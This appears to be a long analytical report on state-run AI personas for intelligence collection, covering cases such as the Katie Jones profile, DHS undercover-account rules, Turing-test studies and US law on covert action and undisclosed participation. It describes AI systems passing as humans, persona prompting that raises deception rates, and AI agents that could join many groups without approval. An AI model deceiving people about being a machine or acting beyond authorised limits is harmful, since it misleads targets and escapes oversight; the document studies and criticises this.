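# State-run AI personas for intelligence collection: law, ethics, developer policies and norms

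## What a state-run AI persona is and what it collects

An AI persona is an invented online identity whose pictures, life history or conversation come from AI, and whose operator wants people to believe it is a real person. A state-run persona is operated by an intelligence service, a military command, a police force, or a contractor acting for one of them. Governments used fake accounts long before AI could help. The older kind, run by a person who hides their identity, is usually called a sock puppet. An officer who makes up a name, borrows a photograph and types every message is running a sock puppet. If a program generates the face or writes the messages, the account is an AI persona. The boundary is blurry, since one account can have a generated face and a human typist.

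The best-known early case is probably a mixture of that kind. In the spring of 2019, a LinkedIn user named Katie Jones was connecting with people in Washington's foreign-policy circles. Her profile described a woman in her thirties with a fellowship at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, and degrees in Russian studies from the University of Michigan. Its 52 connections included a deputy assistant secretary of state, a senator's aide and Paul Winfree, an economist under consideration for a seat on the Federal Reserve. In *Spy used AI-generated face to connect with targets*, Satter (2019) reported for the Associated Press that Katie Jones did not exist. Several specialists told him that her portrait looked like it was made by a generative adversarial network, a pair of programs trained against each other until one of them produces realistic pictures. Invented people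 were already common on LinkedIn, but the picture was new, according to NATO StratCom COE (2019), a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga. Makers of fake profiles usually used stolen or stock photographs rather than a generated face.

Nobody has shown who ran the account. Jonas Parello-Plesner, a think-tank director whom spies had once approached over LinkedIn, thought it looked state-run. Satter describes invitations and acceptances, but no conversation in which Jones asked anybody for anything. The case is therefore evidence only of first contact, and what was meant to come next is unknown.

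The operator of a state-run AI persona hides from people that they are talking to a machine and that a government agency runs it. A chatbot that answers questions about forms on a tax office's website is different, even if it has a first name, because its users know that it is a machine and that the tax office runs it.

Impersonating a real person differs from inventing a persona because it also wrongs the person whose name is used. In 2010 a US Drug Enforcement Administration agent opened a Facebook account in a young woman's name without her knowledge, posted her photographs, including pictures of her son and niece, and sent and accepted friend requests as her, according to *Social Media Monitoring*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Impersonation is also harder for a machine, because it may have to convince people who know the real person, while an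 invented persona only has to convince strangers. Earlier attempts reviewed in *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) failed against acquaintances and did much better against strangers. For that paper, the researchers built a system to imitate one of themselves from ten years of private messages, then had it chat with that author's friends and colleagues. The friends picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds, too few to distinguish from guessing.

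### Collection and influence

Collection means gathering information for intelligence purposes. An influence operation is an organised effort to change opinion or behaviour, often by people who hide their part in it. Fake accounts are used for both, and one sales brochure contains an example of each.

*When your “friends” spy on you* (Rueckert, 2023), an investigation for the journalism network Forbidden Stories, describes a 93-page pitch from S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, a surveillance company with current or former offices in Singapore, Sri Lanka, Britain and Israel. The pitch was among more than 500,000 documents that hackers took from the Colombian armed forces. S2T offers its clients fake accounts that it calls avatars. In the pitch's example of intelligence collection, an operator starts from a "database of known activists" and picks targets to investigate further. An avatar can then befriend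 a target, ask to join a closed group the target runs, and gather what it finds there. In the influence example, the operator starts from a local political issue, identifies a group's talking points, and has a network of avatars post them and like and share one another's posts.

Collection and influence operations differ in purpose, but from outside they can look alike for a while. An avatar that joins a protest group only to read its messages may have to post something to stay, and its posts can influence the group. Much of the public evidence about state-run fake accounts comes from influence operations, because those have to be visible to work. That evidence applies only partly to collection.

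It is unclear whether Colombia bought anything from S2T. Its military met seven vendors in early 2022, including an S2T reseller. One distributor allied with S2T confirmed sending a proposal but said the army had not contracted it. Rueckert and partner newsrooms identified one probable client, Bangladesh's military intelligence directorate, from trade data on a shipment around the end of 2021. In a cover letter to the Colombians, S2T listed "anti-government activists" with terrorists and cyber criminals as the malicious groups its tools would help fight.

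S2T's avatars were close to sock puppets. According to Rueckert, an intelligence or police agent ran the account, and software automated some of the work. The brochure was circulating among Colombian analysts in March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. The Katie Jones profile had an AI-generated face but, as far as anyone knows, no AI-generated conversation. Generated faces and AI conversation have since appeared together in the 2024 US special operations request and in Overwatch, the AI undercover accounts sold to American police.

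### From reading to recruiting

How much a persona collects depends on how many of roughly five steps its operator takes, each giving access to information that the previous step did not.

The lowest level is reading public posts from an account that hides its owner. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) calls this masked monitoring and lets its officers do it under an alias, though Facebook's rules require real names. Officers may only watch, so they may not send a friend request or ask an administrator for entry to a private group. Masked monitoring is routine. The Record's *Probe reveals DHS relies on fake social media accounts to investigate targets* reports that the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, sued for the department's records and found 14 internal templates that let officers obscure their affiliation, 12 of which explicitly permit fake accounts.

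The next step is joining a closed group or befriending someone online. In February 2026 the reporter Ken Klippenstein published leaked plans for a new DHS category, "masked engagement", that allows this. According to his article *ICE Masks Up in More Ways Than One*, officers may friend people, follow them and join groups under a false identity, provided they stop short of "substantive engagement", a term the department leaves vague. Customs and Border Protection defines the purpose as "accessing Publicly Available Information", although only members can read posts in a closed group. An unnamed senior official told Klippenstein that more than 6,500 agents and intelligence operatives could use the category. The details rest on one reporter's leak, but when asked, the department defended its undercover powers and did not deny the programme. People run these accounts, and nothing Klippenstein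 reports involves AI.

At the third step, the persona starts talking to people. An operator can mostly stay silent in the earlier steps, but a silent account learns only what others happen to write. Police who pose as a fellow activist or what Brookings' *How to reform police monitoring of social media* calls an "alluring stranger" can communicate directly with a target and also see posts by the target's contacts. DHS calls its own version "undercover engagement" and allows it only on a limited and intermittent basis.

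The fourth step is elicitation, which means drawing information out of someone in conversation without revealing the purpose. The operator now has a particular person in mind and something specific to learn. An Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) template that the Brennan Center obtained describes undercover agents who need to "befriend or become business associates" with the people they investigate.

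In the last step, the operator recruits the target or breaks into the target's devices. Kevin Mallory, a retired CIA officer, got a 20-year prison sentence in 2019 for passing details of top secret operations to Beijing. The relationship began when a Chinese agent posing as a recruiter wrote to him on LinkedIn. *When avatars come alive*, a paper by an investigative journalist and a cybersecurity researcher, recounts cases published by Israel's security service of alleged agents whom Iran ran inside Israel over Telegram. S2T's brochure describes breaking into a phone. The avatar sends a link, and once the target clicks it, the operator can switch on the phone's camera.

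In Meta's report *Taking Action Against the Surveillance-For-Hire Industry*, Agranovich and Dvilyanski (2021) divide much the same activity into three phases: reconnaissance, engagement and exploitation. They argue that public debate focuses on the hacking in the last phase, although the earlier phases make it possible. Their scheme suits firms that sell hacking, but it has no obvious place for someone like Mallory, whose phone nobody needed to hack.

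### What AI changes

Collecting intelligence through conversation, unlike reading public posts, required a fluent persona, and the human labour involved limited how much of it could be done. William Evanina, then head of US counterintelligence, told Satter that it was more efficient to sit in Shanghai and "send out friend requests to 30,000 targets" than to dispatch a spy. Sending 30,000 invitations was already easy in 2019, but answering the people who accepted took a lot of work, because each handler can keep up only so many conversations, in the languages they write well and during the hours they are awake.

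A language model loosens all of these limits. Adding a persona used to take up a share of someone's working day, but now it takes some computing and some supervision, and the persona can reply at any hour. How useful this is to an agency depends on whether people notice that they are talking to an AI.

The best evidence on whether a program can pass as a person in conversation is an experiment that the cognitive scientists Jones and Bergen first circulated in 2025. *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026) reports it together with a longer replication. An interrogator exchanges text messages with a person and a program at the same time, and after five minutes has to pick the person. A program that nobody can tell from a human would win half the time. In the first experiment, 126 undergraduates and 158 paid online participants completed 1,023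 games. Some programs were told little more than to pass as human, while others were also told to play an introverted young person familiar with internet culture. In the replication, 205 new participants played 396 games of fifteen minutes each, with GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had retired. ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, served as a check that interrogators were paying attention.

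| Program | Picked as the human, 5 minutes | Picked as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | not tested | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, no character | 38% | not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | not tested |

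When GPT-4.5 played a persona, interrogators judged it, rather than the real person, to be the human nearly three times in four. People who knew about language models or frequently used chatbots were not reliably better at telling the two apart.

The test was harder than intelligence work in one respect, because every interrogator knew that one of the two witnesses was a machine and was trying to identify it, while someone who accepts a LinkedIn invitation usually is not. It was much easier in another respect, because the programs only had to seem human during fifteen minutes of small talk, whereas cultivating a source takes weeks and requires finding things out. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting one or more hours would be a better guide to long-running deception.

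The gap between the rows with and without a character suggests that a human still has to supply the character. Bergen made a similar point in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, saying that the models can appear human-like but may be worse at identifying what that requires. A newer result weakens this point. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a Turing test in Finnish and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own role instructions from the description of the game that the human players received. They had predicted that Finnish judges would beat chance, because models are trained on far less Finnish than English. Of 36 judges, 17 finally picked the human, 16 picked the model and 3 were undecided. Judges who relied on colloquial language did worse than chance. Thirty-six games cannot rule out a modest advantage for the judges, but they make it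 doubtful that a smaller language protects its speakers from being fooled.

Closed groups may be better protected. Segersven and Henttonen describe an earlier test among rock climbers in which the model knew the slang and the facts but could not talk convincingly about fear or the discipline of training. Generated group discussions were also somewhat easier to spot in *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), where participants told them from human discussions 61% of the time. That study used GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, both now old.

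AI could change the number of targets more than any other part of this work, and that number was already large. DW's *Facebook warns 50,000 were targets of spyware* (2021) reported that Meta, in its 2021 action against seven surveillance firms, suspended around 1,500 mostly fake accounts and warned about 50,000 people that they might have been targets. That is roughly thirty people per account, though the ratio is crude because the firms had other ways of reaching people. It also dates from a time when humans had to write most of the messages.

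### What AI leaves as it was

A persona that makes claims about the offline world needs offline evidence to support them. Intelligence officers call the arrangements that provide it backstopping. Katie Jones had almost none. Keir Giles, a Russia specialist in London, grew suspicious because he knew the field and had never heard of her, and the think tank and the University of Michigan each told Satter that they had no record of such a person. A more convincing face would not have solved these problems. ICE did more extensive backstopping for the fake university it ran between 2017 and 2019 in a sting over visa fraud, inventing staff and creating social media profiles for the school. EFF says the sting led to more than 170 arrests. A model could now write the staff biographies for such a school, but it could not add a name to the University of Michigan's records.

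Platforms are also still an obstacle, though some do more than others. In 2019 LinkedIn did not check who was opening a profile, and the Jones account disappeared only after the Associated Press asked about it. Meta has been more aggressive. Agranovich and Dvilyanski write that a platform has no scalable way to tell whether such targeting is legitimate, so Meta acts against it "regardless of who's behind it" and directs governments to its channel for lawful requests. In January 2023 Meta sued Voyager Labs, a surveillance firm that had sold to Colombian military intelligence, over 38,000 fake accounts that Meta said had scraped data on 600,000 users.

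Someone then has to judge how useful and reliable the collected material is. Winfree told Satter, "I literally accept every friend request that I get", and many of the roughly 40 other people Satter interviewed routinely accepted invitations from strangers. An analyst who treated those 52 connections as 52 relationships would have been badly wrong. People in chat groups boast, joke and repeat rumours, and a persona that chats with a talkative stranger all night will collect more of this along with anything useful, which leaves more to check. AI can do some of the sorting, but an officer who acts on the result still has to judge whether the person meant what they said.

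Three questions apply to every case in the rest of this report: who authorises the persona, who can refuse to supply it, and who finds out about it. DHS changed its authorisation rules by creating a new category, so that friending people and joining groups no longer required undercover approval. An officer with a sock puppet needed little from anyone except an account, but an AI persona also needs a model, and the model's developer may have rules about its use. Giles found Katie Jones because he happened to know her supposed profession. The S2T brochure became public through hackers, the DHS templates through a lawsuit and masked engagement through a leak. None of these discoveries began with the government concerned telling the people it had watched.

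## The 2024 US special operations request and the law that covers it

In October 2024 the news site The Intercept published a page from what it reported was a 76-page list of technologies that the Joint Special Operations Command (JSOC) hoped companies would develop (*The Pentagon Wants to Use AI to Create Deepfake Internet Users*, 2024). JSOC is part of Special Operations Command (SOCOM) and runs some of the US military's most secret missions. On the page, JSOC wrote that special operations forces were "interested in technologies that can generate convincing online personas" for social media and other sites. The request is unusual because the only purpose it gives is intelligence collection.

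### What JSOC asked for

The entry, Joint Special Operations Command's (JSOC) *User-Generated Content Support*, covers faces, video, scenery and sound. Each face had to look like a unique human being who "does not exist in the real world". JSOC would choose traits such as age, gender and ethnicity, and the supplier had to be able to produce photographs of identity-document quality on request. JSOC also wanted selfie video that looked as if the invented person had filmed it, with an artificial landscape and matching background noise.

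JSOC's minimum was five invented people whose pictures and video could get past software checks, including those of social media platforms. Its goal was ten who could also convince a human viewer, with five more faces in reserve. These numbers are small compared with the thousands of accounts that much of the worry about AI personas concerns. JSOC wanted enough footage of each person to withstand closer inspection, whereas Katie Jones had only one portrait.

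The entry does not mention conversation. Its title mentions voice, but the only sound JSOC specified was the ambient noise of a location. JSOC named StyleGAN, a picture generator that Nvidia released in 2019, for the faces, but it named no language model. An officer would presumably still have typed the messages or found other software to write them.

JSOC explained the intended use in one sentence, saying its forces would "gather information from public online forums". It did not say whether the personas would talk to anyone, whether the forums might have American members, or what legal authority would cover the work.

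The sentence also fits the specification badly, because reading a public forum does not require a face, let alone a selfie in front of matching scenery. The Intercept suggests that JSOC may want to get past the selfie-video checks that many government services now use to confirm that applicants are real. JSOC may also have used "public" loosely, as Customs and Border Protection seems to do when it lets officers join closed groups to read "publicly available" information. Or it may have expected people to ask its personas for pictures, which mostly happens to accounts that talk to someone. The entry does not show which explanation is right, though which rules apply depends on the answer.

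### The influence requests of 2023 and 2025

SOCOM had already asked for deepfakes, meaning AI-made pictures, sound or video that pass for real recordings, for use in persuasion. The Intercept's *U.S. Special Forces Want to Use Deepfakes for Psy-Ops* reports that in October 2022 SOCOM added a section on influence technology to its standing call for research proposals. The text is in The Intercept's *U.S. SOCOM Procurement Document Announcing Desire to Utilize Deepfakes* (2023). SOCOM wanted tools for "influence operations, digital deception, communication disruption, and disinformation campaigns", including a new generation of deepfakes to carry messages. The section is under the heading "Next Generation Effects", along with directed-energy weapons and offensive hacking tools. It includes collection only as a first step, in which SOCOM would sift social and local media and take over people's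 internet-connected devices to learn which messages a population would accept.

In 2024 JSOC instead put its persona item under "Advanced Analytics" and gave "INTEL" as the lead organisation, presumably its intelligence staff. Nothing in the specification would stop a unit from using a persona bought for collection to persuade people, but the stated purpose matters a good deal in US law.

A newer SOCOM list, published in 2025, again concerned influence. The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) reports that the command wanted AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision, to "increase the scale of influence operations" and "suppress dissenting arguments". SOCOM also wanted software that could get into the profiles and networks of people who try to discredit its messages, and use what it found to write a message tailored to each person. Gathering this information looks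 like intelligence collection, but its only purpose would be to influence those people.

In response to the 2025 list, SOCOM spokesman Dan Lessard told The Intercept that the Defense Department's AI framework requires human oversight and decision-making. He said the command's internet-based influence work complied with US law and policy, and that "these operations do not target the American public". His comment on the law was about influence work, and The Intercept's report on the 2024 personas includes no comment from the command.

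### What came of the request

No contract for the persona item appears to be public, which may be partly due to the nature of the list. Joint Special Operations Command's *2023 Technology Interest Items List* (2023), the notice for what seems to be the previous year's edition, says that the list is not a call for proposals and that JSOC expected no immediate contracts from it. Its purpose was "to inform and influence industry's internal investment decisions". JSOC also made two versions, a secret one and an unclassified subset. Any more specific plans for personas could be in the secret version, and a purchase could also stay out of public records.

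The influence items from U.S. Special Operations Command (SOCOM) had a more direct route to funding because they were in an actual invitation for proposals, the *BAA for Advancement of Technologies for Use by Special Operations Forces*. Summaries of the invitation give budgets of $3 million to $15 million per project, and a later amendment keeps it open until December 2030.

The other public notices from 2025 and 2026 cover related subjects. SOCOM amended its call in 2025 to add AI agents, with an emphasis on unmanned systems, according to DefenseScoop. That December it asked companies for ideas in *USSOCOM RFI TE 26-2 Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Modular Capabilities for SOF* (2025), with replies due in January 2026. JSOC held its own talks with industry, announced in *SOF Modernization Industry Engagement* (2025).

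The request most similar to the 2024 one came in September 2026, when the Defense Department invited small businesses to develop AI-generated "personalities" for decoy mobile phones. *Pentagon wants to use AI-generated 'personalities' for decoy cellphones* (Peck, 2026) explains that the decoys are meant to confuse hostile AI that looks for patterns in phone metadata such as location. Their purpose is concealment, not collection or influence. The special operations community also sees itself as a target of AI-enabled deception. One of its leaders had warned a month earlier that such deception threatens future missions and makes a large conflict more likely, according to *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict* (Tucker, 2026).

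### Covert action, and why collection falls outside it

The strictest US rule on secret activity abroad is the covert action statute (50 U.S.C. 3093). Congress wrote most of it in 1991 after the Iran-Contra affair, in which White House staff secretly sold arms to Iran and used the proceeds to support rebels in Nicaragua. The statute defines covert action as government activity intended to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while keeping the government's role hidden.

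Before a covert action starts, the president must determine that it supports identifiable foreign policy objectives and is important to national security. This determination, called a finding, must be in writing, though in an emergency the president has up to 48 hours to have it written down. The finding must name every agency that will take part and cannot authorise an action that has already happened. The intelligence committees of the House and Senate normally learn of the finding before the action begins. In extraordinary circumstances the president may tell only eight congressional leaders, but since 2010 the other committee members must be given at least a general description. The statute also forbids any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media".

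The definition excludes "activities the primary purpose of which is to acquire intelligence", so none of this applies to them. JSOC's personas fall outside the statute because one sentence in its request is about gathering information. The decoy phones probably fall outside it too, under a separate exclusion for traditional measures that protect the security of government operations.

The law treats covert action and intelligence collection so differently because they carry different risks and happen on different scales. In covert action, a government tries to change something in another country while denying responsibility, and the president has to answer for the consequences if it goes wrong. Collection goes on all the time through thousands of sources, so no president could sign for each one, and a spy who only listens leaves the situation roughly as it was.

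That last argument suits a silent account better than one that talks. A persona that spends two months in a separatist group's chat, agreeing with people, sympathising with them and asking what they plan to do next, may well encourage somebody. Under the statute this still counts as collection if the main purpose is to acquire intelligence, whatever the effects. If the other government finds the account, it may not care much what the Americans' purpose was.

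### Section 1631 and the military's own persuasion

Congress has exempted most of the military's secret persuasion, as well as intelligence collection, from the requirement for a finding signed by the president. The covert action statute has an exception for "traditional" military activities. The congressional report that accompanied it in 1991 tied that phrase to operations under a military commander, before or during hostilities, where the overall American role is acknowledged or will be. A secret social media campaign in a country at peace did not fit that description well.

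Congress widened the exception twice. In 2018 it declared clandestine military operations in cyberspace to be traditional military activities (10 U.S.C. 394). Section 1631 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020, enacted in December 2019, did the same for clandestine operations "in the information environment". It explicitly covers operations away from hostilities, for purposes that include influence and deterrence, provided the president or the secretary of defense has authorised them. In return, the Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees every quarter on significant operations in the information environment, including all clandestine ones.

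Major John Tramazzo, an Army lawyer who has advised JSOC, discussed the 2018 provision in an article for the Modern War Institute at West Point responding to SOCOM's deepfake plans. He thought the provision "likely" exempted deepfakes in support of military campaigns from the covert action rules. He argued that their harm to American credibility outweighs any benefit outside armed conflict, but he wanted the military to develop them for deception in war. Tramazzo sorted deepfakes by whose likeness they use, with a separate category for wholly invented people. He suggested a use that the US military might consider for nearly every other category, but gave only Russian and Chinese examples for invented people.

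Section 1631 might also cover some intelligence collection. One of its listed purposes is "preparation of the environment", a military term for getting to know a place and building up access there before an operation. In practice this can be hard to tell from spying. The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the Defense Department often described clandestine activities as preparation of the environment, which made them traditional military activities instead of intelligence and so kept them away from the intelligence committees. A persona that watches a forum in a country where troops may one day operate would fit the description of either preparation of the environment or spying.

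If the Pentagon does call it intelligence, the National Security Act (50 U.S.C. 3091 and 3092) also requires the president and the heads of agencies to keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including significant planned ones. The act does not define "significant", and it lets agencies consider the need to protect sensitive sources and methods when they decide how to report. A programme of five personas may appear in briefings only as a line in a budget. Congress would have more reason to hear about software that could put a persona into every forum in a country.

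| What the persona is for | Approval the law requires | Who in Congress should hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection, by an intelligence unit | The department's own officials | Intelligence committees, under the general duty to inform them |
| Secret influence abroad, by the CIA | A written finding by the president | Intelligence committees, normally before it starts |
| Secret influence abroad, by the military under section 1631 | The president or the secretary of defense | Defence committees, every quarter |

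The gap in political sign-off is therefore widest at the CIA. It is smaller in the military, where a persona used to collect intelligence may not need approval from anyone as senior as the secretary of defense and does not have to be covered in a quarterly briefing on information operations.

### Joining American groups without saying so

The covert action statute is about conditions abroad. The rules that protect Americans from their own intelligence services are mostly in *Executive Order 12333* (White House, 1981), which Ronald Reagan signed. George W. Bush amended it in 2003, 2004 and 2008, most extensively in July 2008 through *Further Amendments to Executive Order 12333, United States Intelligence Activities* (Bush, 2008).

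Section 2.9 of the order covers undisclosed participation. Under the 2008 text, nobody acting for an intelligence agency may "join or otherwise participate in any organization in the United States" without telling the organisation's officials about the connection. Undisclosed participation is allowed only under procedures that the attorney general has approved, and only if the head of the agency, or someone the head has designated, decides that it is essential to a lawful purpose. Even then, the participant may not join in order to influence the organisation or its members, unless the participant is acting for the FBI in a lawful investigation or the organisation consists mainly of foreigners and seems to be acting for a foreign power.

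JSOC is not on the order's list of intelligence agencies, but the Defense Department's own procedures cover any part of the department that carries out foreign intelligence work. The tenth procedure in the current version, DoD Manual 5240.01 (2016), puts section 2.9 into practice and also covers organisations abroad that count as US persons. It exempts reading public web pages that ask for no identifying details and involve no communication with a person. The five faces with selfie videos in the 2024 request would serve no purpose for that kind of reading. If JSOC's personas registered for accounts or talked to people, the manual's rules on joining organisations would apply wherever an American organisation was involved.

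Section 2.9 does not bind a psychological operations unit that runs a persona for influence, because the unit is not doing intelligence work. The ban on military propaganda aimed at Americans does restrain it, but The Intercept notes that compliance is hard to guarantee on an internet without borders.

The order's protections all depend on the president. By its own terms, the order creates no rights that a court could enforce, so members of a group that an agency has secretly joined cannot sue under it. A president can also rewrite it without asking Congress, and perhaps without telling anyone. In December 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order does not have to issue a new one. The Steady State's *Executive Order 12333*, a commentary from a group of former national security officials, expects the order to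 become a "central battleground" under President Trump. It cites a 2025 presidential memorandum on domestic terrorism and Trump's talk of an "enemy within" as an early warning.

### One persona in three forums

To see how the rules combine, suppose a special operations intelligence unit wants to learn where an armed group buys its drone parts. The unit invents an engineer named Tomas, gives him an AI-generated face, and uses a language model to write his messages. It wants only information and is not trying to change anyone's mind.

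Tomas joins a drone-building forum run and used by foreigners. The covert action statute does not apply, because the purpose is to acquire intelligence. Section 2.9 does not apply either, since the organisation is not in the United States. The unit needs whatever approval the department's own rules on human sources require. It also has to coordinate with the CIA, because the executive order puts the CIA director in charge of coordinating clandestine collection abroad "through human sources or through human-enabled means". If the operation is significant, the intelligence committees should be told. US law requires little else. The operation may break the law of the country where the forum's members live, but that does not make it illegal under US law.

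If the same forum turns out to have some American members, it is still foreign, so section 2.9 still does not apply. The forum itself would become a US person only if Americans made up a substantial part of it, and the order gives no percentage for that. But the unit may deliberately collect information about the individual Americans only for an authorised mission and within certain categories, such as foreign intelligence, and it must use the least intrusive technique feasible. If Tomas asks an American member to say who sold him his motors, that is deliberate collection. If the American's remarks turn up in a thread that the unit was reading because of somebody else, the collection is incidental, and the manual's rules are looser. When the target was abroad, the unit may keep such material for up to 25 years while it decides whether it needs it. The manual does require extra consideration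 when the volume or sensitivity of what the unit gathers on Americans is high, which would be likely if the software saved the whole forum.

The unit also has to know that the members are American. Under the manual, it may presume that a person whose location is unknown is a foreigner unless it has specific information to the contrary. Most people on a forum use nicknames and do not mention their citizenship. The unit may therefore presume that an American who posts in good Spanish about propellers is a foreigner until it gets specific information that he is not.

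Tomas then joins the online members' group of a hobby association with an office in Ohio. He is now participating in an organisation in the United States, so the unit must either tell the association's officials who is behind him or obtain approval under the manual's procedure, which requires a finding that his undisclosed participation is essential. Tomas may not try to steer the group, and the unit may not collect information solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. The executive order also gives the FBI the leading role in collecting foreign intelligence inside the country, and it bars other agencies from doing so to learn about Americans' domestic activities. A special operations unit would have trouble justifying its presence, and the natural course would be to pass the matter to the FBI.

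An association with an office is easy to classify, but many groups today exist only as a chat channel, with moderators in two or three countries and a server owned by a large company. The Pentagon's earlier procedures, from 1982, defined an organisation within the United States by physical location, which gives no clear answer for a group that has none. If nobody can tell where a group is, the presumption about unknown locations again favours treating it as foreign. Three retired teachers in Arizona who run an anonymous political channel might get less protection than the hobbyists in Ohio, only because they do not publish an address.

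### Whether software can join a group

These rules were written with human infiltrators in mind. Section 2.9 begins with "No one acting on behalf of" an intelligence agency, and CIA's *Procedures Relating to Undisclosed Participation in Domestic Organizations* (1979), an earlier set of rules, covers what "a CIA employee" may do. The argument that a program falls outside the rules because it is not a person is weak. The officer who sends Tomas into the association is acting on behalf of the agency, just as an officer who typed the messages by hand would be, and the association ends up with a secret government member either way. It would be surprising if a Pentagon lawyer advised otherwise. But courts rarely get to interpret the order, and the executive branch does not seem to have published an opinion on the question, so the answer depends on advice that outsiders cannot read.

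Being a machine probably doesn't exempt Tomas from the rules in the foreign forum either. Intelligence services classify collection by the source of the information, and the drone builder who answers his questions is a human source even when a machine is asking.

The more serious difficulty is that the procedures depend on someone making a decision about a particular organisation. With a human infiltrator that happens naturally, because an officer proposes to join a group, a superior asks why, and the effort involved makes both of them think about it. An AI agent instructed to find out where the drone parts come from could follow links between forums and join a dozen groups in an afternoon, some of them American, without anyone having found that joining any of them was essential. Either the software has to stop for approval each time, which makes it much slower, or somebody approves a whole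 class of groups in advance, and then the finding means much less than it did when section 2.9 was written.

The ban on influence has a similar weakness because it covers only participation "for the purpose of influencing the activity of the organization or its members". An officer can truthfully deny having that purpose even if a friendly, tireless persona becomes one of the most active members of a small group and changes what everybody talks about. This effect stayed small with human agents because one person can only talk so much.

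The unit may also be able to get around the rules by buying the results from a company. A contractor who runs Tomas for the unit is clearly acting on its behalf. The case is harder when a surveillance firm already has its own fake accounts in thousands of groups and sells what they gather to many customers. The firm joined those groups before the unit became a customer, so it is at least arguable that nobody joined on the government's behalf.

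Software could make the rules easier to enforce because a program can record every group it joins and every message it sends, while a human infiltrator reports only what he remembers and chooses to mention. An inspector general could check this record against the approvals, and the Pentagon could make keeping it a condition of using the software. The 2024 entry has requirements for pictures, video, landscapes and sound, but none for keeping a log.

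## The US military's fake-account networks, 2011 to 2024

Before JSOC's 2024 request, the US military had spent more than a decade running fake accounts or paying contractors to run them. Three episodes are public in some detail: a software contract in 2011, a network that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022, and a campaign against a Chinese vaccine that Reuters exposed in 2024. All three were influence programmes, and nobody has shown that any of them collected intelligence. They are still relevant to collection because they reveal more than any other public cases about how the Pentagon supervises fake personas.

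### The 2011 persona contract

In March 2011 the Guardian reported that US Central Command (CENTCOM), which oversees American military operations in the Middle East and Central Asia, had hired Ntrepid, a newly formed Californian company, to build an "online persona management service" for $2.76 million. According to the Guardian's story, which Common Dreams (2011) republished, up to 50 operators would each control up to ten identities, for a maximum of 500. Every persona needed a convincing background, history and supporting details. The contract also required technical cover to make the personas seem to live in different parts of the world, and operators had to be able to work "without fear of being discovered by sophisticated adversaries".

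These were sock puppets, and ten per operator gives a rough idea of how far software could stretch one person before language models.

CENTCOM's spokesman, Commander Bill Speaks, said that the technology supported "classified blogging activities on foreign-language websites" to counter extremist and enemy propaganda. The languages included Arabic, Farsi, Urdu and Pashto. He said none of the activity was in English because using such technology to address American audiences would be unlawful. In a statement to Boing Boing (*US military launches Operation Sock Puppet*, 2011), he also promised that the military would not use the software with American audiences or on websites based in the US, including Facebook and Twitter.

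The first assurance treated language as a proxy for nationality, although many Americans read Arabic or Farsi. The second covered only the Ntrepid software. It may have been true, but it left out the military's other activities, and Reuters later found that the military had begun using fake social media accounts by 2010.

The Guardian believed the contract belonged to Operation Earnest Voice, a programme that began in Iraq as a psychological weapon against al-Qaida's online supporters and reportedly grew to $200 million. General David Petraeus, then CENTCOM's commander, told a Senate committee in 2010 that it aimed to counter extremist ideology and be "first with the truth". His successor, General James Mattis, told the same committee that it sought to disrupt the recruitment and training of suicide bombers. It is unclear who ran the programme, because the Pentagon's inspector general in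 Iraq had said the multinational forces there managed it, not CENTCOM. CENTCOM refused to say whether the persona software ordered in 2011 was in operation, and the public knows almost nothing about what the military did with it.

### Labelled websites and unlabelled accounts

The military disclosed its role in much of its online persuasion. In 2009 General Dynamics Information Technology (GDIT), a large defence contractor, won a contract to run foreign-language news sites for Special Operations Command under the Trans-Regional Web Initiative. In *U.S. Influence Operations*, DiResta and Perrino (2022) count ten sites, all of which disclosed their military backing. After government auditors criticised the programme's poor coordination with embassies, Congress cut off its funding, then $22 million a year, for fiscal year 2014. Some of the staff GDIT laid off went to work for Sputnik, the Russian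 state news agency.

The sites came back under new names in 2016 and 2017. Their "About" pages still named CENTCOM, but their social media accounts had no obvious label. At nearly the same time, accounts under invented people's names began sharing links to the sites.

According to Daily Dot, a CENTCOM official sent Twitter a list of 52 Arabic-language accounts in July 2017 and asked for special treatment, which in practice gave them the advantages of verified accounts without the visible blue tick. The journalist Lee Fang reported the story from Twitter's internal documents. He points out in *How Twitter Aided the Pentagon's Covert Online Propaganda Campaign* that Twitter claimed throughout to shut down every state-backed influence operation. Daily Dot also reported that the operators of one CENTCOM account deleted the disclosure of its military affiliation and, around the same time, gave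 it a profile photograph that Stanford researchers later identified as a deepfake. The account's new description presented it as an unbiased source of news for Iraqis and Arabs.

### The 2022 takedown

In July and August 2022, Twitter and Meta removed two overlapping sets of accounts and gave data on them to Graphika, a company that analyses social networks, and the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group. Their joint report, *Unheard Voice* (2022), covers almost five years of covert campaigns aimed at Central Asia, Iran, Afghanistan and the Arabic-speaking Middle East. Meta removed 39 Facebook accounts, 16 pages, two groups and 26 Instagram accounts. Twitter's original dataset held 299,566 tweets from 146 accounts, some of which belonged to openly military websites. The report sets those accounts aside.

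Some of the invented people had faces made by generative adversarial networks, the technique that probably produced Katie Jones's face. Others had photographs of real people, including a doctored picture of the Puerto Rican actor Valeria Menendez and a picture from a dating site. Accounts in the Iranian group often claimed to be Iranian women and listed jobs such as teacher or political analyst. In the Central Asian group, the invented people posed as administrators of ten sham news outlets, an inexpensive form of backstopping that gave them jobs and made the outlets appear staffed.

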